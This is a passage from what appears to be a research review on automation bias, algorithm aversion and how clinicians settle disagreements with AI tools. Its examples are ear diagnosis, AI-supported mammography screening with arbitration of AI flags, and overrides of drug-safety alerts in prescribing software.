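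These students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so automation bias can't simply be too much trust. A student busy with the moving target probably used the aid as a substitute for checking the gauges, and on the whole it was a good one. Students responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events with the aid, compared with 83.7 without it. Removing the aid would have eliminated the bias but also reduced the number of correct responses. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how dangerous the missed events are.

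### Abandoning a machine that is better

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with about 2,400 people, some in a university laboratory and others online. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and used application details to predict how well MBA students had done. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. One group made 15 practice predictions and saw after each how they and the model had performed. Other groups saw only their own results, saw only the model's, or had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's in ten further cases, earning a dollar for each prediction close enough to the truth.

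The model was more accurate than the people in all five studies, so betting against it usually cost money. People who had seen the model's results were still less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform a person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that lay people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from another person. This preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

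These findings can all be true because the experiments put people in different situations. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the model's errors before asking them to commit to a method. Logg and colleagues mostly asked for estimates without first showing people such a record. Skitka's students could find the aid's errors only by looking away from another task. People seem to trust a machine less after being shown its mistakes, but to overlook mistakes they would have to find themselves. They also find it easier to prefer an algorithm's judgement to a stranger's than to their own.

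### Physicians and a false classification

Most participants in these early experiments were students or members of the public. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, recruited physicians online and asked them to decide whether to give an experimental drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The instructions said that an AI system had classified each patient as highly or poorly sensitive to the drug. After each decision, the physicians immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

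The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

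The physicians' own choices made the labels look right. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30, only because fewer of the second group received the drug. To discover the error, a physician had to compare treated patients across the two groups. A hospital could make the same mistake if its staff treated patients according to a risk score and then took the results as proof that the score worked.

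But that trap can't be the whole explanation. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing and 70% of patients recovered with or without it, so overall recovery rates differed between the two labels only by chance. The physicians still gave the drug to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct answer was zero for both. Vinas and colleagues suggest that people credit a treatment when they see many treated patients recover, without asking how many would have recovered anyway.

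The physicians had no medical history or test results to go on, so trusting the label at first was reasonable. The experiments included no group that received the same labels from a human colleague. An earlier version with members of the public didn't explicitly say the classification came from an AI, and its results were similar, so the physicians may have been deferring to an official-looking label rather than to a machine. Their opinions of AI didn't predict how they treated patients. Unlike the people Dietvorst and colleagues studied, they were never told that a particular label was wrong.

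### Clinicians and an accurate AI

The ear-disease study introduced earlier covers the more common situation in which the AI is usually right. Three professors and ten residents diagnosed 100 ear images without help, then again three months later with the AI's answers on the screen. Each image had three possible main diagnoses. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* breaks down the results by experience.

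| Group | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Accepted the AI's answer after first differing from it | Right after rejecting it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Professors | 79% | 90% | 50 of 76 | 11 of 26 |
| Senior residents | 65% | 94% | 157 of 187 | 14 of 30 |
| Junior residents | 54% | 87% | 188 of 236 | 8 of 48 |

Overall, the clinicians were right in 32% of the 104 cases where they rejected the AI's answer (their override precision). In the rest, either the AI was right or both were wrong. The AI was right on 95 of the 100 images. Together with the study's counts of how diagnoses changed, this implies that the AI was right in 64 to 69 of the rejections and that both were wrong in two to seven. The clinicians therefore lost a net 31 to 36 correct diagnoses by rejecting the AI's answers.

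They were better at spotting the AI's errors than their override precision of 32% suggests. By the same arithmetic, when their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, they rejected about 70% of its wrong answers and only about 15% of its right ones. Most rejections were still mistakes because the AI's right answers outnumbered its wrong ones by at least eight to one in these disagreements.

In the ear study, even professors were wrong more often than right when they rejected the AI's answer. Professionals may not expect this. For *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 Dutch heart doctors in 2020 and 2021 about a proposed diagnostic system. One said that a doctor with a gut feeling that something was wrong "would always overrule the system".

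The clinicians' final diagnoses were right 90% of the time, up from 64% without help but below the AI's 95%. Rejected advice accounts for only about half of the gap between the clinicians and the AI. In 33 assessments, a clinician first gave the correct answer, then gave a wrong one three months later with the AI's correct answer on the screen. The researchers attribute these changes to ordinary inconsistency. Better advice about when to trust the AI might not have prevented them.

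Several features of the study favoured the AI. Two otologists labelled the images used to train the model and mark the answers, so a professor who disagreed with them counted as wrong. The researchers also dropped every image on which those two disagreed, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. The clinicians saw still pictures, typically for about three seconds, and could not examine a patient. Because everyone worked without the AI first, some of the improvement may have come from practice or memory.

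### Do people and AI do better together?

One test of people working with an AI is whether they do better than they would without it. A harder test is whether they also do better than the AI alone. The ear clinicians passed the first test but failed the second.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The results were worse for decisions than for creating content. Combining the two tended to improve results when people were more accurate than the AI to begin with, and to make them worse when the AI was more accurate.

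The experiments predate the present generation of AI systems, but this last result should still hold because it follows from the override arithmetic in the previous section. As an AI becomes more accurate, people have fewer errors to catch and more correct answers they could wrongly override, so they have to choose their overrides more carefully. But an average over experiments doesn't show that a particular hospital should remove its doctors. Experimenters often give the person and the AI the same information, which leaves out the broken-leg cases in which a person would have most to add.

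### Disagreement at work

Field studies have less clear-cut results, and some are more encouraging. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two models that predicted admission about equally well. Each model scored every applicant from 1 to 10, and the two scores differed for 73% of applicants. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show the admissions officers. The officers saw only that score, with no indication of how uncertain it was.

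If the officers had simply followed the score, applicants who happened to get the higher of their two scores would have had a clear advantage. Their chance of admission was only 0.42 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that they can rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. However, only about 4% of the applicants who got the lower score were admitted, so an effect of that size would still raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

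The admissions officers were also reading essays and recommendation letters, and the university had told them to treat the score as a rough guide to where to focus. They may have ignored it, or used it but discounted small differences. The experiment shows that professionals don't always follow a score they are shown, but it can't show whether their decisions were good, because admissions has no correct answers to check them against.

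Child-welfare workers in one study appear to have spotted an algorithm's mistaken scores. Lee and colleagues describe the 2020 study, by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, of staff who screen calls to a child-abuse hotline. The staff were less likely to follow the algorithm when the score they saw was a mistaken estimate of the risk, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. But Sele and Chugunova (2024), whom Lee and colleagues also cite, found that people monitoring an algorithm intervened less often on its least accurate recommendations.

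### What the remedies change

Marwaha and colleagues argue that physicians do not know what to do with a prediction that conflicts with their own view, and that an accurate algorithm is of little use unless it can change their minds when they are wrong. They suggest structured procedures for handling disagreement, but they present an argument and do not report a trial. An obvious risk is that a system good at changing physicians' minds may also lead them to accept its errors.

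One simple procedure is to have experts record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion first became noticeably more likely to defer to it. This procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several forms on lay people working with a simulated AI, including making them decide first and making them wait for the answer. With these designs, people followed the AI's wrong suggestions less often than when they received a suggestion with an explanation. They also gave the poorest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a hospital that chose its software based on staff ratings might well reject the safer version.

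Following fewer wrong suggestions doesn't necessarily raise overall accuracy. The ear clinicians accepted 16 wrong answers from the AI, so preventing all of these errors would have gained at most 16 correct diagnoses. If the same remedy had also led them to reject 20% of the AI's right answers instead of 15%, they would have lost about 22. Whether experts should judge a case before or after seeing the AI's answer therefore needs testing both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues wrote in *Who Goes First?* (2022) that the effects of this order were still poorly understood.

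Explanations change how readily people accept an algorithm's answer. In diagnostic tasks with medical students, explanations improved decisions when the algorithm was right and worsened them by a similar amount when it was wrong. If the algorithm is right 95% of the time, explanations therefore clearly raise average accuracy. But they also make the person less useful for catching errors in the other 5% of cases, which is the reason many institutions give for having a person there. Columbia University reports that physicians deferred especially strongly when they read a language model's explanation before forming their own view.

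Displaying the AI's confidence might help experts decide which answers to doubt, but only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. The ear study didn't test whether this helps, because its clinicians saw no confidence figures. Software can also hide its least reliable predictions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* that this approach assumes people will then decide as they would have without AI. That assumption may be wrong, because a doctor could take a missing prediction as a sign that there is nothing to find.

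Giving people a little control over an algorithm seems to reduce algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. This mainly addresses distrust, but it should also improve accuracy where the algorithm is better than the person and the permitted changes are small. However, a limit tight enough to prevent bad corrections would also prevent a doctor from acting on a decisive fact that the algorithm had not taken into account.

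In aviation experiments, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias led them to follow fewer wrong instructions from an automated aid, but did not reduce the number of events they missed when the aid failed to announce them. Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, so a second reviewer who relies on the same aid may add little protection.

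Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some professional pilots in simulated flights that they would have to answer for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, though careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered seeing instrument readings that would have justified their decision but had not been there. An expert can therefore be sincerely wrong about why they agreed with a machine, and a note made before the machine's answer appears is better evidence of what they thought.

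## How do radiologists and AI share decisions and settle disagreements?

Breast screening offers the best evidence on this question, because screening programmes were settling disagreements between experts long before they had AI. A screening mammogram is a breast X-ray of a woman without symptoms, and roughly one in 100 to 200 leads to a cancer diagnosis. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two trained readers judge each mammogram separately. The woman gets the all-clear if neither reader finds anything suspicious. Otherwise, the case usually goes to arbitration, where another reviewer or a panel decides whether to recall her for more tests.

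Some British breast screening centres arbitrate only when the two readers disagree, while others review every proposed recall (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*). In Germany, one suspicious reading is enough to call a consensus conference of both readers and at least one head radiologist (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). American radiologists usually read mammograms alone (AuntMinnie, *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?*).

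*Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* uses data from 122,969 Norwegian examinations. Readers sent 8.8% of them to a consensus meeting, and 3.2% of all examinations ended in a recall. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations. Another 1.7 per 1,000 were interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next. Readers missed some of these, and others grew after a scan that showed no sign of cancer.

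A second reader helps most when the two readers make different mistakes. Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues surveyed 49 British units for *Symposium Mammographicum Conference 2021* (2021) and recommended that neither reader see the other's opinion.

### Computer-aided detection

American radiologists, with no second reader to rely on, adopted software early. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) system for mammography in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying extra for its use in 2002. By 2008 radiologists used CAD on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. A radiologist would read the scan, then turn on the software's marks and decide whether to change her assessment.

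*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 129,807 that they read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. They caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. But radiologists who worked both ways caught a significantly smaller share of cancers with CAD.

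The most likely explanation is that radiologists got used to dismissing CAD's marks, including the occasional correct one, because CAD marked far more harmless spots than cancers. Some may also have been reassured when CAD marked nothing, which would be automation bias.

Today's AI is much more accurate than the CAD systems Lehman and colleagues studied, but its prompts can still make radiologists less suspicious. In the 2024 study *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 examinations, half from women with cancer. With AI prompts, they flagged 46% of the examinations, compared with 59% without them. They cleared many more healthy women, but the share of cancers they caught fell from 84% to 78%.

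### Three ways of sharing the work

In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI software gave every mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains. The radiologists could see the software's findings as they worked. The comparison group had ordinary double reading.

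Warren and colleagues tested a design in which AI replaces the second reader. They took old mammograms from two London centres and paired the first reader's original decision with the verdict of an AI system made by Google. Where a centre's rules required arbitration, pairs of readers judged the case afresh. Pairs of readers also arbitrated the decisions of the original two human readers, to allow a comparison of the two arrangements.

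The German PRAIM study, which Eisemann and colleagues report, used AI mainly as a second alarm:

1. The software tags the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist.
2. The radiologist reads each examination without seeing any marks from the software.
3. If she calls an examination normal that the software rates as highly suspicious, an alert appears and shows her where to look.
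4. She reconsiders, and either accepts the alert or rejects it.

| | MASAI | Warren and colleagues | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | Sorts cases into single or double reading | Replaces the second reader | Tags normal cases and raises a second alarm |
| Women | 105,915 | 45,602 | 461,818 |
| Type of study | Randomised trial | Old scans with new arbitration | Radiologists chose when to use AI |
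| Cancers found per 1,000, with and without AI | 6.4 and 5.0 | 7.8 and 7.6 | 6.7 and 5.7 |
| Women recalled, with and without AI | 2.2% and 2.0% (first 80,033 women) | 3.9% and 4.2% | 3.7% and 3.8% |
| Change in human work | 44% less reading | 46% fewer readings, 53% more arbitrations | Not measured directly |

The MASAI recall figures come from the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, and the other MASAI figures come from the review *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The detection rates are not comparable across columns, because the programmes differ and Warren and colleagues also counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later.

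MASAI has the strongest evidence because it randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or a comparison group. A fall in interval cancers is a better sign of benefit than a rise in detected cancers, which is not enough on its own because some tumours would never have caused harm. NE Herald's *Fewer hidden tumors?* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the comparison group after two years, or 12% fewer. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial aimed to show that AI-supported reading was no worse. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, reports 16% fewer invasive interval cancers in the AI group.

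Going by MASAI's detection rates, the AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening might have found many of the other extra cancers anyway, though finding them earlier may still help those women. Others may have been harmless. Two years of follow-up isn't enough to distinguish the two kinds.

Sorting also carries a risk for women whose cancer gets a low score. In *Performance across different versions*, the software version used in MASAI gave 87% of the cancers found by screening in Norway a score of 10. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the scans of the other 13%. A newer version gave 93.5% of the cancers a score of 10.

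Replacing the second reader with AI halves the number of human readings for the cases the AI can process. The saving in work is smaller, because AI and people disagree more often than two people do, and each disagreement needs arbitration. Warren and colleagues estimated a 40% saving in reading time, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. A related study of British screening, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, put the increase in arbitration readings at 60% and the saving in total reader time at 32%. If senior staff do most of the arbitration, a centre could save many hours of reading and still be short of senior staff.

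PRAIM's results depend heavily on a statistical correction. Some radiologists read the "normal" scans with the AI software and switched to their old program for the rest, so the two groups of women differed. Before correction, the AI group had 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.0 in the other group, and a higher recall rate (4.5% against 3.8%). After correction, the gap in detection widened and the difference in recalls nearly disappeared. Eisemann and colleagues got similar results when they checked the correction in several ways, but a randomised trial would not have needed one.

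Researchers tested all three designs in countries that already used double reading. A study of AI with a single reader found no significant benefit, as AuntMinnie reports, and the software missed 15 of 171 cancers.

### What happens when only the AI is suspicious?

PRAIM's alert improves on CAD in that it appeared in fewer than 1% of examinations in the AI group, and only after the radiologist had reached her own conclusion. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts, of which 204 led to a cancer diagnosis. That is about one in 11, often enough to make each alert worth checking carefully. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, though the other radiologist may have caught some.

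Radiologists rejected 1,156 of the alerts, just over half. Nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer.

Other studies have counted cases that the software flagged for recall but human readers did not. In the GEMINI study in Aberdeen, de Vries, Lip and colleagues ran AI alongside normal double reading for 10,889 women (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, 2026). In Germany, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues added AI as a third reader for 15,356 women (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, 2026). The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study did the same for about 55,000 women.

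| Study | Cases only the AI flagged | Dismissed | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ScreenTrustCAD | about 1,870 | about 1,780 | 86 | 19 |
| GEMINI | 1,345 | 1,290 | 55 | 11 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 861 | 712 | 149 | 10 |

Panels dismissed about 95% of AI-only flags in ScreenTrustCAD, 96% in GEMINI and 83% in Lehnen and colleagues' study. This may be sensible, since most of the flags were surely false alarms. But the ScreenTrustCAD results suggest that panels apply a stricter standard to the AI than to other radiologists. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, panels recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by one radiologist alone but only 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone. Yet Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that 22% of the women recalled on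 the AI's flag had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled on one radiologist's.

The gap would probably have been smaller if panels had judged both kinds of flag by the same standard. But the gap doesn't prove bias, because the software may have flagged a few obvious cancers along with many doubtful spots. A radiologist who flags a scan can also explain why to the panel, while the software usually provides only a score and a box around the suspicious area.

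De Vries and colleagues recorded why reviewers dismissed flags. In 54% of cases the area looked the same as on the woman's previous mammogram, and in 30% it had benign features. Reviewers spent no more than 30 seconds on most flags. Three of the 11 cancers were found in these quick reviews, so a quick review wasn't always a careless one. Four of the 11 had already been through arbitration. A human reader had apparently been suspicious, a panel had overruled that reader, and the AI's flag led to a second review that reversed the panel's decision.

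Follow-up is not finished in any of these studies, so we don't yet know how many of the dismissed women had cancer. The panel sends these women home without further tests, so the selective-labels problem described earlier applies until follow-up is complete. Warren and colleagues could answer the question because they used old scans and knew what happened to the women afterwards.

In the AI arrangement, the panels rejected about 3,980 recalls that the software or the first human reader had proposed (calculated from the study's rates). Of the women involved, 117 had cancer, so the panels were right about 97% of the time. The software had flagged 93 of the 117. Of those 93 cancers, routine screening found 13 at the time, 28 appeared as interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening round.

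These dismissals removed most of AI's advantage in finding cancers early. Before arbitration, the AI or the first reader had flagged 32% of the women who went on to have interval cancers, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 9% and 6%.

If the panels had accepted every flag, they would have caught the 117 cancers but recalled about 3,860 more healthy women, or 33 for each cancer. The recalls they did approve included only about four healthy women for each one with cancer. By the formula given earlier, accepting every flag would be justified only if missing a cancer did more than 33 times as much harm as a needless recall.

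Not every recall would have led to a diagnosis, either. Among the 84 women whose cancer's location was known, the software had marked the wrong place in 36, so a doctor who followed up the marked area might have found nothing. UCLA Health's *AI may help identify breast cancers missed by mammograms* makes a similar point about studies in which AI finds signs of interval cancers on old scans. The studies estimate that AI can find signs of 5% to 78% of these cancers, which shows what doctors might have detected but doesn't prove that AI reduces the number they miss.

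Earlier mammograms can help panels decide which flags deserve a recall, but they can also mislead, since a slow-growing cancer may look much the same in images taken three years apart. Of the 93 women with cancer whom the software flagged but the panels did not recall, about three-quarters had earlier images. In two-thirds of those cases, the readers said that the images had changed their decision. But readers said the same in 60% of all arbitrated cases with earlier images, so comparing images may also have prevented many needless recalls.

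### Teaching software when to hand a case over

Deferral avoids some disagreements by settling in advance whether the AI or the radiologist should judge each case. When software learns from past cases how to make this division, AI researchers call it learning to defer. The best-known medical example is CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) at Google described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*.

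CoDoC learns from the diagnostic AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the correct answer for each past case, and doesn't analyse the mammograms themselves. It estimates whether the AI or the clinician is more often right in each range of scores. If, for example, the AI did better on scans scoring below 0.2 or above 0.8 and clinicians did better in between, CoDoC would let the AI decide the cases at both ends and send the middle ones to a clinician. On past British screening data, it produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading with arbitration, missed no more cancers and cut clinicians' work by 66%.

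This automates the selective overriding described earlier, but it relies on the AI's score, so a clinician never sees a case in which the AI is confident and wrong. Lehnen and colleagues describe a 65-year-old woman with a triple-negative cancer, an aggressive type. The software gave her scan a score of only 2 out of 10, and just one of the two human readers spotted the cancer. Under MASAI's rule, a single radiologist would have read that scan, and nobody would have read it under a system that cleared low-scoring scans automatically.

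CoDoC was a simulation, so it couldn't show how radiologists would behave if they read only the difficult scans. Later studies have brought related ideas into clinics, mostly with fixed thresholds instead of a rule learned from clinicians' past decisions. In PRAIM, the largest of these studies, the software tagged only the scans it could classify with high confidence, and radiologists still read every scan. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the 57% of scans tagged "normal", detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower.

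If radiologists had not read the scans tagged "normal", screening would have missed the cancers they found in them. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 such scans, or about one in 7,700. To find them, they recalled 1,905 women, so 99% of those recalls were false alarms. A programme short of radiologists could reasonably decide that their time was better spent elsewhere, but it would have to tell the public that no human reads some women's mammograms.

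De Vries and colleagues simulated a more cautious arrangement, in which the AI replaces the second reader only when it and the first reader agree that a woman needs no recall. If either is suspicious, a second person reads the scan. Combined with the extra review of scans that only the AI flagged, this would have found 10.4% more cancers than double reading, with up to 31% fewer readings and about the same number of recalls. The simulation assumes that first readers would be just as careful after learning that the AI usually replaced the second reader.

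### Who should give way?

Some philosophers argue that a clinician should defer to an AI that is at least as accurate. Grote and Berens (2020), whose argument Pozzi and colleagues discuss, imagine that a dermatologist and an algorithm classify a skin lesion differently, with about equal confidence. They think deferring to the algorithm would be reasonable because it probably learned from the opinions of several experts. Bjerring and Busch (2021) argue that a doctor has a duty to follow a system that draws on more knowledge than the doctor has, but they worry that doctors would then pay too little attention to what patients want.

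Pozzi and colleagues reply that researchers often overstate AI's accuracy, and that a clinician still has to explain her decision to the patient. Warren and colleagues' results also show that an AI system can be as accurate as a human reader overall and still raise so many false alarms that a panel would be wrong to accept every alarm.

If clinicians are instead free to overrule the AI, a person remains responsible for the decision. A radiologist who wrongly rejects a flag may also face a legal claim, which a later section covers. But if ScreenTrustCAD's panels did hold AI flags to a stricter standard, their freedom to overrule the AI may have delayed some women's diagnoses.

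Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose calling in a second physician whenever the AI contradicts the first. They argue that two doctors can question each other's reasons and share responsibility for the outcome, while an AI can do neither. Arbitration in screening already works much like this. The objection that there is no time for a second opinion doesn't apply to screening, since a woman without symptoms can usually wait a few days. The main drawback is the extra arbitration.

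A weakness of this rule is that nobody checks cases where the doctor and AI agree. Pozzi and colleagues point out that both can be wrong, and that agreement may then make the doctor more confident in a mistake. In Warren and colleagues' AI arrangement, 68% of the women who later had interval cancers were flagged by neither the first reader nor the software. Many of those cancers may not have been visible, but a rule that responds only to disagreement could not have caught any that were.

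Pozzi and colleagues, two of whom work at Delft University of Technology, argue that the right response depends on why the doctor and the AI disagree. They describe several possible sources:

- They may have different evidence. If the doctor knows something the AI doesn't, or the other way round, she should combine what both know.
- They may have the same evidence but weigh it differently. The doctor could repeat a test, look for more evidence or settle on an intermediate diagnosis.
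- They may put different values on the possible outcomes. An AI may recommend a drug to prevent a clot while a doctor avoids it for fear of bleeding. More data may not settle that, and the patient's own wishes should count.

They conclude that medicine should not have one standard procedure for every disagreement, and that an unresolved disagreement can be useful if it makes a doctor more careful.

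That conclusion fits their main example, the choice of treatment for one patient with a blood clot, better than it fits screening. A programme that reads hundreds of thousands of mammograms can't treat each disagreement as a new ethical problem, and it must decide whether to recall each woman. But it could use their distinctions within a fixed procedure. If a panel dismisses a flag because the area hasn't changed since the last mammogram, it is relying on further evidence, and the programme can check later how often that reason proved sound. If the panel thinks cancer is possible but too unlikely to justify a recall, it is weighing the harm of a missed cancer against the harm of an unnecessary recall. The programme should set one threshold for that decision instead of leaving it to each day's panel.

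Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, also ask whether doctors should tell patients about a disagreement. In screening, a woman who learned that a panel had dismissed an AI's flag might report a new lump sooner. But in Warren and colleagues' study, about 97% of the women whose proposed recall the panels rejected had no cancer, and telling all of them would cause some of the worry that arbitration is meant to prevent.

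## What happens when computer alerts meet bedside judgement?

A breast-screening panel can take days to settle a disagreement with software, but a doctor prescribing drugs on a hospital ward usually has to do so alone, in seconds, and may face another disagreement a few orders later.

Prescribing software checks each order against the patient's record, including allergies, age, kidney function and other drugs. If the order breaks one of its rules, the software shows a warning. This is called an interruptive alert, because the doctor can't complete the order without responding. She can cancel the order, change it, or override the alert. Some systems also prompt her for a reason.

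A doctor can be right to override an accurate alert. The alert may warn that two drugs can disturb the heart's rhythm when taken together, but the doctor may already know this, have no better drug to offer and plan to monitor the patient. Researchers therefore ask whether an override was appropriate, which reviewers usually judge from the patient's record. The share of overrides judged appropriate is these studies' closest measure of override precision.

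### Why doctors see so many false alarms

In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of earlier studies, van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) cite a test of pharmacy software on 16 important drug interactions. Sensitivity ranged from 44% to 88% and specificity from 71% to 100%. Suppose a hospital's software catches 88% of dangerous orders and wrongly warns about 10% of safe ones. If 1% of orders are dangerous, 10,000 orders work out like this:

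| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous order | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Safe order | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,078 | 8,922 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,078 alerts, 990 (92%) are false. A doctor who writes 50 orders a day would see about five alerts daily, but only one every two or three days would be about a real danger. If the software wrongly warned about 2% of safe orders instead of 10%, she would see one or two alerts a day, and 31% of them would be correct.

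Van der Sijs and colleagues describe alert fatigue as a mental state in which too many alerts use up a person's time and energy, so she may ignore important ones along with the rest. In one survey they cite, 22% of general practitioners admitted overriding drug-interaction alerts without checking them. In another study, override rates rose from about 50% to 75% over five years. Either fatigue or a growing number of useless alerts would explain this rise.

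### Who is at fault when most alerts are overridden?

Override rates are high nearly everywhere. Van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of most kinds of drug-safety alert, but only about a quarter of serious overdose alerts. In a 2025 preprint, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed report an average override rate of 79.8% for drug-interaction alerts. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across studies.

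Much of that spread comes from the type of alert. Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, studied three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Clinicians overrode 73% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. About 60% of the overrides that the researchers assessed were appropriate, but the share was 98% for duplicate-drug alerts and only 2.2% for alerts that recommended a different drug because of the patient's poor kidney function.

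An earlier study led by Nanji, which HealthExec's *Study* summarises, found that clinicians overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts and that about half of those overrides were appropriate. The figure for drug-interaction alerts in primary care was 68.2%, according to *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*

In 2015 Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced its own prescribing system, which staff had spent years adjusting to suppress unhelpful alerts, with a commercial one. Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, found that the commercial system had much higher rates of both alerts and overrides. The number of alerts rose about fivefold. Clinicians probably had not suddenly become less careful, so the change of software seems to explain most of the increase in overrides. The new system also showed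 its alerts at a later step in the ordering process, which may have made doctors less willing to go back.

The researchers found no harm in 43 cases where clinicians overrode a warning against a prohibited drug combination. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a harm that occurs in one case in 20 could be absent from a sample of 43.

Later, in the hospital's intensive care units, two pharmacists reviewed 2,448 overrides made with the commercial system and judged 82% of them appropriate. Override rates alone were a misleading guide to where clinicians were making mistakes. Clinicians had overridden 97% of the kidney alerts, often with good reason, since about half of the kidney overrides in the review concerned electrolytes such as potassium and had little clinical importance. They overrode only 2% of the alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, but most of those overrides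 were mistakes.

Inappropriate overrides can harm patients. In those intensive care units, a possible or definite drug injury was about six times as likely after an inappropriate override as after an appropriate one, though nearly all of the injuries were only possibly due to the drug. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises an earlier study of more than 47,000 alert overrides in intensive care, most of them appropriate. The researchers identified seven adverse drug events, which were more likely after inappropriate overrides.

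Even a high share of appropriate overrides can mislead. Suppose two doctors each receive the 1,078 alerts in the example above and override 90% of them, one after reading every alert and the other by clicking through them more or less at random.

| | Careful doctor | Tired doctor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alerts overridden | 970 | 970 |
| Safe orders let through | 960 | 891 |
| Dangerous orders let through | 10 | 79 |
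| Override precision | 99% | 92% |

Both doctors have the same override rate, and both are right in more than nine overrides out of ten. But the tired doctor lets through 79 of the 88 dangerous orders that the software caught. To tell the two apart, a hospital has to check what happened to the correct alerts, which means reviewing accepted alerts as well as overridden ones.

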